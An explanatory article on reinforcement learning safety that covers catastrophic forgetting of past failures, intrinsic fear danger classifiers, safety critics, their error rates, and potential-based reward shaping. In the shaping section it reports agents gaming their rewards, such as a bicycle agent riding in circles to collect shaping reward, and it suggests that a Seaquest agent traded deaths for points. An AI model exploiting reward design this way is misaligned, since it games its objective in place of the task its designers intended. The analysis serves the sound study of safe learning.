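# Penalising States Near Known Failures: Reward Shaping and the Limits of Learned Danger Classifiers

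## Background: how an agent learns from reward, and why it repeats its disasters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Designers have used it to train game players, robots and, more recently, language models. Some of the errors an agent makes are much worse than others. A robot can try again after dropping a cup, but no later success makes up for a car hitting a pedestrian. One way to make agents more cautious might be to train a second model on the situations that came before past failures, then subtract a penalty from the agent's reward whenever it enters a similar situation. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) presents the best-known form of this proposal. Understanding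 why designers might want a second model, when they could simply penalise the failure itself, requires some background on reinforcement learning.

### Reward, value and the Q-function

The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, a rule that gives the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, written π, which assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

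A toy car is driving round a long bend. Its state is its speed, a whole number from 1 to 8, and its actions are *slower*, *hold* and *faster*. At each step it receives a reward equal to its current speed. If it chooses *faster* at speed 8, it leaves the road and receives a reward of −100, and the run ends. Every run starts at a low speed.

The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three steps at speeds 5, 6 and 7 are worth 5 + 5.4 + 5.67 = 16.07. Holding speed 8 indefinitely is worth 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80.

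The Q-function puts a number on each choice. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that knew the true Q-function would need no other guidance, since it could always pick the action with the highest value. Q-learning estimates those values from experience. Each step yields a transition (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′), and the algorithm moves its old estimate some way towards a target:

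Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. When the run ends at s′, the target is r alone. Suppose α is 0.5 and the estimate for *faster* at speed 8 is 60 when the car first tries it. The target is −100, so the estimate drops to 60 + 0.5 × (−160) = −20. *Hold* now has the higher estimate, so the car stops accelerating at speed 8, except for the occasional random action that Q-learning agents take to explore.

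A table of 24 numbers is enough for this car, but no table could hold an entry for every possible camera image. For larger problems, designers replace the table with a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an estimate for each action. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between estimate and target. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play video games this way.

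Successive moments of a game look nearly alike, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that training a network on such correlated samples can be inefficient and unstable. The DQN therefore stores recent transitions in a replay buffer and samples from it at random for each update. *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) describes the usual design as a fixed-size circular buffer in which each new transition replaces the oldest. In the standard DQN, it holds a million transitions. For small tasks, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) takes 10,000 as the default. The 2013 paper already noted the limitation that the buffer does not distinguish important transitions from trivial ones.

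### Why a large negative reward may not be enough

A catastrophe is a state or outcome that the agent's designers want it never to reach, even while learning. Lipton and colleagues define catastrophes more loosely, as states that an optimal policy would visit rarely or never, so they can count losing a life in an Atari game as one. The base reward is the reward the environment gives before any danger penalty is subtracted. The obvious way to discourage a catastrophe is to include a large negative number in the base reward when it happens, like the −100 for the car.

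The agent learns nothing from that number until it has received it. *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state before it has been in that state or a similar one. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, conclude that agents that don't know beforehand which actions are catastrophic are sure to take some of them. Those mistakes use up computing time in a simulator, but on a real road they rule the method out. A punishment after the fact can't satisfy the "even while learning" part of the definition.

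Even if the designers can tolerate some crashes, an agent that uses a neural network instead of a table may keep crashing after the first few, when it would be expected to have learned to stop.

Suppose the toy car has a small network and a buffer of 10,000 transitions, and makes one update per step on a random batch of 32. It crashes often early on, and at some point the buffer holds 200 crashes, 2 per cent of the total. Nearly half of all batches then contain at least one crash. Once the car learns to hold at speed 8, the crashes stop. Each safe step then overwrites an old transition, so the share of crashes shrinks. When only one crash remains, a batch contains it about once in 312 updates. After 10,000 safe steps from the last crash, that crash is overwritten too, and no later update includes the result of choosing *faster* at speed 8.

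The remaining data make another crash more likely. Every run starts slowly and speeds up, so the buffer is full of transitions in which *faster* had good results at speeds 3, 5 and 7. Because the network uses the same weights for all speeds, an update that raises its estimate for *faster* at speed 7 tends to raise the estimate at speed 8 as well. With no crashes left in the buffer, nothing lowers that estimate. Once it exceeds the value of *hold*, the car accelerates off the road. The new crash enters the buffer and the estimate falls, but another 10,000 safe steps can push the crash out again. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that had to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember that it shouldn't.

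Researchers call the underlying effect catastrophic forgetting: a network trained on new data loses what it learned from old data. (The adjective describes the loss of knowledge; the phrase is older than its use for accidents.) Lan and colleagues write down the mechanism for a single update. If the network f has just learned from an example xₜ, its output at some other input x changes by approximately

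−α · L′ · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(xₜ)⟩

where L′ is the slope of the error at xₜ and the bracket measures how far the two outputs depend on the same weights in the same direction. For a table the bracket is zero whenever x and xₜ differ, since each entry is its own weight. The car's entry of −20 would stay at −20 for a billion safe steps. Random exploration might still push a table-driven car off the road now and then, but it would never come to prefer the edge through forgetting. The price is that a table learns nothing about speed 8 from speed 7. An agent that must generalise, because it will never see exactly the same camera image twice, has to accept some interference between states.

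A larger punishment doesn't fix this. A reward of −10,000 pushes the estimate lower while the crash is in the buffer, so the estimate may take longer to drift back, but it has no effect on updates that no longer include the crash. A buffer that discards nothing helps, but crashes still become rare in it. After ten million steps, 200 crashes make up one transition in 50,000, and a batch of 32 would contain one about every 1,560 updates. Lipton and colleagues argue more generally that whatever a good policy avoids becomes a vanishing share of its training data.

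### Whether current methods still forget

Lipton and colleagues described these relapses in the deep Q-networks of 2016, which kept causing catastrophes at a steady rate on simple tasks. *Trial without Error* (2017) traced persistent failures in Pong to the same cause. Work from 2025 and 2026 finds the mechanism in much newer algorithms, though mostly in a different kind of test.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case. It trained three algorithms on four simulated car parks in succession, with 500,000 steps on each. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which discards its data after each round of updates, lost the first skill soon after training on the second began. So did Drama, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which keeps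 a buffer of a million transitions, kept parking well in the first layout until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had been overwriting the old for 250,000 steps. The arithmetic is the same as for the toy car, with numbers a hundred times larger. When the researchers mixed the four layouts throughout training, all three algorithms reached about the success rates they had achieved on each layout alone, so the networks had room for all four skills.

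Those agents faced changing tasks, whereas the car on the bend faces one task that never changes. According to Lan and colleagues, agents also forget when the task stays the same, but a large buffer mostly masks it. They trained DQNs on four small games with buffers of 32 to 10,000 transitions, and performance fell markedly as the buffer shrank for every conventional type of network unit they tried. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, also measured forgetting in a DQN on a single task, balancing a pole on a cart. But they define forgetting as inconsistency in the learner's own predictions, which does not necessarily cause the pole to fall.

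An agent can forget safety rules as well as skills. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm perform a series of tasks beside a coffee mug that it must not tip over. Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to keep expected safety costs under a limit, broke the rule more often when the task changed to pressing a button. Violations spiked again when the button task returned, although the rule about the mug had not changed. A variant that subtracted safety costs from the reward and limited changes to important weights avoided the spikes, but it completed only 14 per cent of its tasks, against 85 per cent for Constrained Policy Optimization. Some of its good safety record may therefore come from doing very little.

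Forgetting appears milder in language models. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than models fine-tuned on worked examples, and *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same in the Llama and Qwen families. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) narrows the gap by showing that, with careful settings, training on examples causes far less forgetting than earlier studies reported. All three papers measure the loss of general abilities after new training, not the return to a known disaster. None of these recent works repeats the 2016 test, which kept the task fixed and counted how often the agent went back to a catastrophe it had already met. Large buffers and better algorithms have probably made such relapses rarer, but nothing in these studies suggests that they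 have removed the cause.

In *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, Nijjer (2026) trained agents on four small grid-world tasks in turn, with a buffer that never discarded anything. In all three runs, the agent still forgot one of the tasks. The forgotten task was harmless, and the agent retained the one with deadly lava, so agents do not always forget dangers first. When Nijjer examined the parts of the agent separately, he found that those trained to predict rewards and the ends of episodes had kept almost everything, while the part that chose actions had decayed. Three runs by a single author in tiny worlds are thin evidence, but they suggest that a predictor trained on saved examples can retain what a policy loses.

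### Keeping the memory in a classifier

Designers have tried several ways of preserving the record of failures. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replays the most surprising transitions more often, which gives a rare crash more weight for as long as the buffer holds it. *Look Before You Leap* (2021) recommends separate buffers for safe and unsafe samples, so that training can draw on the unsafe ones more often. Lipton and colleagues tried a similar approach, sampling catastrophes preferentially, and saw no improvement over the plain DQN, but they give no figures, so it is hard to tell how far the two accounts conflict. Shperberg and colleagues store catastrophic state-action pairs in a database and forbid the agent to repeat them. Like a table, such a list is reliable for the pairs it contains but doesn't cover any others.

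A danger classifier is a model that estimates how likely a state is to lead to catastrophe soon. It has its own store of examples, and because it has learned from them, it can also respond to states that resemble them. It cannot prevent the first crash, because it has no examples to store until a crash has happened somewhere.

Most such models are binary classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes, here dangerous and safe. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1 and classifies a state as dangerous if that number is at or above a threshold, such as 0.5. A miss is a dangerous state classified as safe, and a false alarm is a safe state classified as dangerous. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

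When danger is rare, overall accuracy hides the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 200 safe states is right 97.9 per cent of the time, while one that calls every state safe is right 99 per cent of the time. Lowering the first classifier's threshold might cut its misses from 10 to 2 but raise its false alarms to 1,500, which might be worthwhile for a car near pedestrians but a nuisance in a video game. A designer can avoid the threshold by making the penalty proportional to the classifier's raw output, so that a state rated 0.9 receives three times the penalty of one rated 0.3. This still penalises the agent for harmless states that the classifier rates too high, and barely penalises it for dangerous states rated near zero.

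Engineers have long added extra rewards to guide a learning agent, a practice called reward shaping. Some forms of it provably leave the best policy unchanged. Does a penalty on states near known failures also leave it unchanged, or does it change the agent's goal? And can the classifier behind the penalty recognise failures that were not in its training data?

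## Danger states and the classifier that learns them

A danger state is one from which a catastrophe is close. Researchers use "close" in at least three senses, and a classifier that is accurate in one sense can be badly wrong in the others.

### Three meanings of danger

A state is in *reachable danger* if some sequence of actions leads from it to a catastrophe within k steps, whether or not the agent would choose those actions. It is in *likely danger* if the agent, following its current policy, will probably reach a catastrophe within k steps. It is in *unavoidable danger* if no policy can prevent a catastrophe, however long it takes to happen.

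Suppose each step lasts one second and k is 10. A skilled driver on a cliff road is in reachable danger the whole way, because one turn of the wheel would take the car over the edge, but she is very unlikely to make that turn. A car already skidding towards the edge, too fast for its tyres to stop it, is in danger in every sense. An aircraft over the ocean with three hours of fuel left and the nearest runway four hours away will end up in the water whatever the crew does, but nothing they could do would put it there within ten seconds.

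| Situation | Reachable | Likely | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled driver on a cliff road | yes | no | no |
| Car skidding towards the edge | yes | yes | yes |
| Aircraft short of fuel, three hours from the crash | no | no | yes |

When a penalty applies depends on how danger is defined. A penalty on reachable danger applies to the driver at every metre of the road, even if there is no other way home. A penalty on likely danger applies to the aircraft ten seconds before impact, hours after the last decision that mattered. A penalty on unavoidable danger would apply as the aircraft flew out of range of the last runway, when the penalty would have been useful to the crew. Unavoidable danger is also the hardest kind to learn, because it depends on what every possible policy could achieve from a state, not only on what one policy did.

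Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as any state from which a catastrophe can be reached in fewer than k transitions. If any state could follow any other, every state would meet this definition, but they argue that physical environments don't work that way, since a parked car cannot be under water a second later. However, one of their own test tasks has normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit, so a single step could in principle throw the agent off the edge from anywhere. For random environments, they therefore specify in a footnote that distance is the shortest average travel time between states rather than the smallest number of transitions.

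### How intrinsic fear works

Lipton and colleagues call their method intrinsic fear. A DQN chooses the actions, and a second network, with the same design except for its output layer, serves as the danger classifier. The classifier outputs a number F(s) between 0 and 1 for each state s. Besides the ordinary replay buffer, the agent keeps a danger buffer and a safe buffer, which hold individual states.

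1. The agent acts and stores the transition in its replay buffer.
2. If the new state is a catastrophe, the algorithm copies the k states before it into the danger buffer. This k is the fear radius. If the run lasted fewer than k steps, all its states go in. If the new state is harmless, states that the agent left behind more than k steps ago go into the safe buffer.
3. The Q-network learns from a random batch of transitions, with a danger penalty in its target.
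4. The classifier learns from a batch that is half danger states, with the label 1, and half safe states, with the label 0.

The target in the third step is the usual Q-learning target minus the penalty:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The paper's formula omits γ. If s′ ends the run, the target is r − λ. In the toy car example from the first section, if λ = 10 and the classifier gives speed 8 a score of 0.9, the penalty lowers the target for *faster* at speed 7 by 9 points. The penalty therefore applies when the car reaches speed 8, before it has left the road. Q-learning carries the penalty back to earlier choices, as it does with any reward.

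The fear factor λ starts at zero and rises linearly to its full value over a fixed number of steps. Lipton and colleagues report that this made training with large fear factors more stable. It probably helps because a new classifier has random weights. If the classifier rated every state at 0.5 and λ were already 40, the value used in one of their tasks, the penalty would subtract 20 from every target in a game whose reward never exceeds 1 per step.

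### A 1 per cent risk that scores 0.5

The half-and-half batches keep the classifier from settling for the answer that everything is safe. But the sampling also changes what the output means.

Let d(s) be the share of the danger buffer that consists of state s, and m(s) its share of the safe buffer. In a half-and-half batch, the fraction of the appearances of s that carry the label 1 is

F(s) = d(s) / (d(s) + m(s))

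and a classifier that fits its data well will output that fraction. Now let p be the true risk, meaning the fraction of visits to s that a catastrophe follows within k steps, and let b be the same fraction over all states together. The formula becomes

F(s) = p(1 − b) / [ p(1 − b) + (1 − p)b ]

With b = 0.01, states with true risks of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 per cent score 0.09, 0.5, 0.84 and 0.92 respectively. Riskier states still score higher, so the scores are enough for a designer who only wants to rank states. But intrinsic fear multiplies the score by λ, and with λ = 40 the state with the 1 per cent risk receives a penalty of 20 points instead of the 0.4 that the true probability would give.

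The score also drifts as the agent improves. If catastrophes become rarer and b falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the score of a state whose own risk is still 1 per cent rises from 0.5 to 0.99. A designer can correct this by calculating b from the contents of the two buffers and solving the formula for p. Lipton and colleagues call the output a probability but do not describe such a correction. Choosing λ by trial and error may offset some of the excess, at least while b stays constant.

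More recently, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) used similar sampling in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. They trained a classifier to predict falls in a simulated four-legged robot, drawing 80 per cent of each batch from the unsafe buffer. By the same arithmetic, a state of average risk would score 0.8, before a further weighting that counts distant falls less.

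### Labels from a clumsier agent

The intrinsic fear paper defines danger by whether a state has a short path to catastrophe, but its algorithm never computes this. It labels the states the agent passed through before failing, so the labels mark states that were likely to lead to catastrophe under the policy the agent was following at the time.

Suppose the toy car starts out choosing among *slower*, *hold* and *faster* at random, and the fear radius is 3. From speed 8, it crashes on the first step with probability 1/3. If it holds instead, it crashes in the remaining two steps with probability 4/9, and if it slows to 7, with probability 1/9. The probability of a crash within three steps is therefore 1/3 + 1/3 × 4/9 + 1/3 × 1/9 = 14/27, or 52 per cent. It is 19 per cent from speed 7 and 4 per cent from speed 6. These are fair estimates for a car that drives at random.

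Later the car learns to hold at speed 8, which is the best policy in this environment and carries no risk apart from occasional exploratory actions. The danger buffer doesn't change, because it permanently stores states from the car's early failures to keep the agent from forgetting them. The safe buffer gradually fills with visits to speed 8, so m(8) approaches 1. But if two thirds of the danger buffer consists of speed 8, F(8) can never fall below 0.67 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.4, however many safe steps the car takes.

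Lipton and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the best policy rarely or never enters a danger state. Their theorem limiting how much the penalty can reduce return depends on this assumption. It is reasonable for an agent that should keep well away from the edge, but it doesn't fit the toy car, a racing driver or a robot that has to carry a full cup, because they get the most reward at the edge.

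Labels can also err in the other direction. A driver who has never gone over the cliff has many mountain-road states in her safe buffer and none in her danger buffer. A classifier trained on her record would label the edge safe. The edge is safe when she drives, but the classifier would not warn a passenger who took the wheel.

### What the experiments found

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on two small tasks and three Atari games, comparing it each time with an otherwise identical DQN. They designed the first task, Adventure Seeker, to make a DQN fail. The agent stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1, starts somewhere in the middle half, and moves left or right by 0.01 per step, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward equals the position, so staying high earns more, but going past either end is fatal. The agent only has to learn a threshold above which it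 should always move left. The plain DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it ended up moving right at every position. With a fear radius of 5, a fear factor of 40 and a phase-in of 1,000 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

In Cart-Pole, the second small task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. The plain DQN settled at a constant rate of failure. Intrinsic fear with a short radius gave mixed results: some runs survived for millions of steps, while others failed many times. In the bad runs, the researchers found that the classifier flagged exactly the five moves before a failure, when no push could save the pole. A penalty there added little to what the agent would learn from the failure itself moments later. In the better runs, the classifier often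 gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5, and the researchers suspect that this gradual rise helped guide the Q-network. They settled on a fear radius of 20.

Ju and colleagues varied the prediction horizon for their walking robot and found that a longer horizon helped it survive stronger shoves. At 50 steps, or one second, however, the classifier became harder to train and too cautious, and performance tended to drop. They recommend 25 steps, although their list of settings gives 5. The right radius evidently depends on how long the agent needs to recover. Five steps are enough on Adventure Seeker's hill, where they cover a twentieth of the slope and the player can turn round.

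For the Atari games, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. The clearest gain came in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road through traffic and scores only when it reaches the other side. The plain DQN scored nothing in a few thousand games, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. The penalty may have helped mainly by giving the agent feedback in a game that otherwise offers almost none. In Asteroids, the agent with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often.

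In Seaquest, the agent scored higher with the penalty but died about as often as without it. The player steers underwater, shoots fish for points, and dies on touching a fish or running out of oxygen. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which extra deaths were worth the points. Another possible explanation is that the fear radius was too short to prevent deaths from lack of oxygen. A player five steps from touching a fish may still be able to avoid it, but one deep underwater with five steps of oxygen left cannot surface in time. The paper does not count the two kinds of death separately, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

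The paper reports nearly all of these gains as curves, so their size is hard to judge. It also concludes that a danger zone seems to be necessary because one alternative, replaying catastrophes more often, failed, but a single comparison is weak evidence for that. Lipton and colleagues tested every agent in the environment where it had trained, against causes of death it had already met. The results therefore concern memory and don't show how the classifier would handle anything unfamiliar.

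### A penalty learned from examples of someone else's mistakes

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, supplied the examples themselves instead of waiting for the agent to die. Their agent walks through a simulated street scene called Sidewalk, where a fatal step ends the episode without a negative reward. The researchers recorded 38 three-step sequences towards the fatal boundary and 38 elsewhere. A network with an external memory compares the agent's last three views with the stored sequences, and the agent receives a penalty when the similarity passes a threshold.

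Episodes could last up to 150 steps. An agent trained with PPO without the penalty survived 115 steps on average. With the penalty, the average rose to 129 steps at a threshold of 0.25 and 135 at 0.60, but fell to 108 at 0.95. No agent averaged a task reward above 0.001, whereas an earlier method that started from a known good policy averaged 0.77. An agent can survive a long time by keeping away from everything, and the researchers compare the behaviour at low thresholds to an anxiety disorder.

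Sanchez and colleagues' previous design judged single images instead of sequences and applied its penalty without a threshold, so the agent always received some penalty. Its episodes lasted only 61 steps. Dividing the total penalty by the episode length gives about 0.49 per step, which is roughly what a classifier trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples would output if it could hardly tell them apart. An agent penalised at every step can reduce its total penalty by dying early. Sanchez and colleagues do not report how often this classifier or the newer one was wrong.

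### Safety critics and dead ends

A safety critic learns about danger without fixed labels. It is a value function like the Q-function, except that it predicts future catastrophe instead of future reward. Write c(s′) = 1 if the next state is a catastrophe and 0 if not. The critic moves its estimate C(s, a) towards the target

c(s′) + γ(1 − c(s′)) C(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the current policy would take in s′. Researchers call this kind of update, which builds the value of one state from the estimated value of the next, a Bellman backup. With γ = 1 and perfect learning, C(s, a) is the probability that the agent will ever meet a catastrophe if it takes action a and then follows its policy. With a smaller γ, nearer catastrophes count for more. At γ = 0.95, an action that leads to certain disaster in 5 steps has the value 0.81, and one that leads there in 20 steps has the value 0.38.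 The gradual rise that Lipton and colleagues saw in their better Cart-Pole runs comes built in, and there is no sharp boundary at step k.

Because a′ comes from the current policy, the critic can also revise its estimates for old experience. Once the toy car has learned to hold at speed 8, the target for *hold* is γ times its own current estimate. Each round of updates shrinks that estimate toward zero, even if the car crashed from speed 8 a thousand times when it was driving at random. The value of *faster* stays at 1. A classifier trained on stored labels could not make that correction. But the critic learns from its own estimates, so an error in one state spreads to the states before it. It can also forget crashes, as a Q-network does, if it trains from a buffer that eventually discards the transitions containing them.

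The same calculation finds unavoidable danger if a′ is the safest available action instead of the one the policy would choose. With γ = 1, a state is a dead end if even its safest action has the value 1. A skid or the aircraft's position can be a dead end, but the cliff road is not.

One difficulty is knowing how far ahead to look. In *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) define a potentially unsafe state as one that is safe for now but will inevitably become unsafe. They assume that every such state leads to a violation within some fixed number of steps, so looking that far ahead is enough to find them all. The number may be small for a walking robot, but for the aircraft, at one step per second, it would have to be at least 10,800.

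Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, avoid a fixed horizon but keep a discount factor, which brings a similar limit back. Their agent learns offline, from a fixed record of past runs, with no trial and error of its own. A state gets the hazard h = −1 if it breaks no rule and h = 25 if it does. What they call the hazard critic then learns the worst hazard that lies ahead under the safest choices, using the target

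(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V(s′))

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state under its safest actions. A state counts as feasible, meaning that some policy can still keep the rules for good, if its value is zero or less. Since the record does not contain every possible action, Keswani and colleagues approximate the safest choice from recorded actions only. An escape that nobody tried does not count.

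By the formula, a state n steps before an unavoidable violation has the value 26γⁿ − 1. With their setting of γ = 0.99, this is positive only if n is 324 or less. Even a perfectly trained critic would therefore classify a state 325 steps from unavoidable failure as feasible, and the aircraft would look safe until its last five and a half minutes. Raising γ to about 0.9997 would cover the full three hours. The limit matters less in the tasks where they counted misses, because those episodes last only a few hundred steps.

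### How often the predictors are wrong

Lipton and colleagues gave no error rates for their classifier, but two of the papers from 2026 report them. The table shows misses as a share of dangerous cases and false alarms as a share of safe ones.

| Predictor and task | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues, robot on flat ground | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Ju and colleagues, robot on uneven ground | 17.6% | 6.1% |
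| Keswani and colleagues, car driving in a circle | 12.5% | 21.9% |
| Keswani and colleagues, four-legged "ant" in a circle | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| Keswani and colleagues, drone run | 25.7% | 32.4% |

The two sets of figures measure different things. Ju and colleagues judged their classifier only on the last five steps of each episode, a tenth of a second in which a falling robot should be fairly easy to recognise. They chose that window to be fair to SafeFall, a rival predictor with a shorter horizon. SafeFall missed more falls (16.8 per cent on flat ground and 24.8 per cent on uneven ground) but raised false alarms less than 2 per cent of the time. It also gave less notice on flat ground, 12 steps against 30 for Ju and colleagues' classifier. They report their classifier's accuracy as about 0.6, but its error rates of 8.0 and 7.4 per cent imply an accuracy of at least 92 per cent. Until someone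 explains the discrepancy, the rates deserve some caution.

Keswani and colleagues used a harder test, counting every step that came before a violation in the same episode, however long before. On the ant task, about one in ten of the steps the critic cleared preceded a violation. Their agents still met the benchmark's safety standard on every task. That standard limits the average cost per episode to 5 or 10, depending on the task, so an agent can meet it with occasional violations.

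Keswani and colleagues also trained the critic on one definition of danger and tested it on another. The critic estimates whether any policy could still stay safe, but the test measures whether this particular agent did. If the critic correctly rates a state as safe and the drone then fails to take the way out, the test still records a miss. They acknowledge that their error rates mix the critic's mistakes with the policy's later actions. To separate the two, they would need to know whether an escape existed from each state, which they cannot determine from a record of what one agent did.

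## Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers use a danger penalty to make an agent cautious, but they use most other reward shaping to speed up learning. If a robot earns a reward only at a distant goal and starts out moving at random, it may never reach the goal, and then it has nothing to learn from. Extra rewards for steps along the way give it feedback sooner. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) compares this to teaching a dog to fetch slippers: the owner first rewards it for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. The owner can stop giving the early rewards once the dog has moved on, but an agent maximises the total reward, including any part the designer meant only as a hint.

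### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it earned a reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

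Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last. Each step between positions has a reward of −1, the step into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 to the reward for each step forward between positions. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns 1. Going straight from the first position to the goal earns 106, but an agent that first goes back and forth 50 times earns 156, and every additional round trip adds another 1.

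The fix is to subtract 3 points for each step back. Going back and forth then loses 2 points, as it did before the designer changed the reward, and every route from the first position to the goal gains the same 9 points.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that this repair works in general. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and add to the reward for each transition

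F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are then optimal with and without the extra reward. This holds even if Φ is a poor guide to the task. In the bicycle example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has a potential of 9.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which the true Q-function of the original task satisfies:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move inside the maximum:

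Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ r + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. When γ is below 1, it has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the shaped task's Q-function. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

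Suppose that, for the toy car from the first section, γ = 0.9 and Φ is ten times the car's speed. At speed 7, the true values of *faster*, *hold* and *slower* are 79, 78.1 and 76.39. Shaping subtracts 70 from each, giving 9, 8.1 and 6.39, so the gaps between them stay the same.

Klassen notes that the same subtraction works for the value of any fixed policy. A policy worth 2 points less than the best one is still worth 2 points less after shaping, so an agent that learns only a nearly optimal policy is no worse off.

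The theorem doesn't guarantee that shaping helps the agent learn. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. The best action in every state then has a shaped value of zero and all others are negative, so the agent can choose the best action without looking ahead. Designers don't know these values before the task is solved, so they estimate them. In one grid world, where a move succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A bad estimate can slow learning by making the agent explore in the wrong places, but it can't change which policy is best.

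### Loops and endings

The cancellation is easiest to see by adding up the shaping rewards over a run of N steps. Each state along the way contributes its potential once as a credit when the agent arrives and once as a charge when it leaves. With the discounting included, only the two ends survive:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

A loop that returns to its starting state adds exactly zero shaping reward without discounting, but may add a nonzero amount with discounting. If the toy car holds speed 7, for example, it loses 7 points of shaping reward at every step. Over an endless run, the discounted losses total 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70, which is Φ(7). Any other endless run from speed 7 also loses 70, so shaping gives the car no net advantage for looping or for avoiding loops.

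If the run ends, however, γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on the final state, which the agent can partly control. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. From a state with potential 0, one action leads to a final state with no reward and a potential of 1,000, and another leads to a final state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the final state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

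The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops, including when time runs out. The agent's final state then has zero potential for that run, even if it has a different potential when the agent passes through it in the next run. Grześ had earlier proposed cancelling the shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back to the states just before the end.

Parr suggests shaping the pole-balancing task with a potential equal to minus the pole's angle from upright, so that the agent quickly learns that tipping over is bad. The agent loses reward as the pole leans. If the pole then falls and the run ends, the potential returns to zero under this rule, and the agent regains the reward it lost. A run that starts upright therefore earns a total of zero from shaping whether or not the pole falls. Shaping warns the agent early, but only the base reward makes falling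 worse than staying up. The same would be true if a designer used a danger classifier's output, with its sign reversed, as the potential.

### What the converse rules out

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. In the undiscounted case, if an extra reward is not a difference of potentials, two routes between the same states must give different amounts of it, say 5 and 3. A designer who knows nothing about the base reward cannot rule out that the second route is better by 1 point under that reward. If it is, the extra reward makes the agent choose the first route, which is worse.

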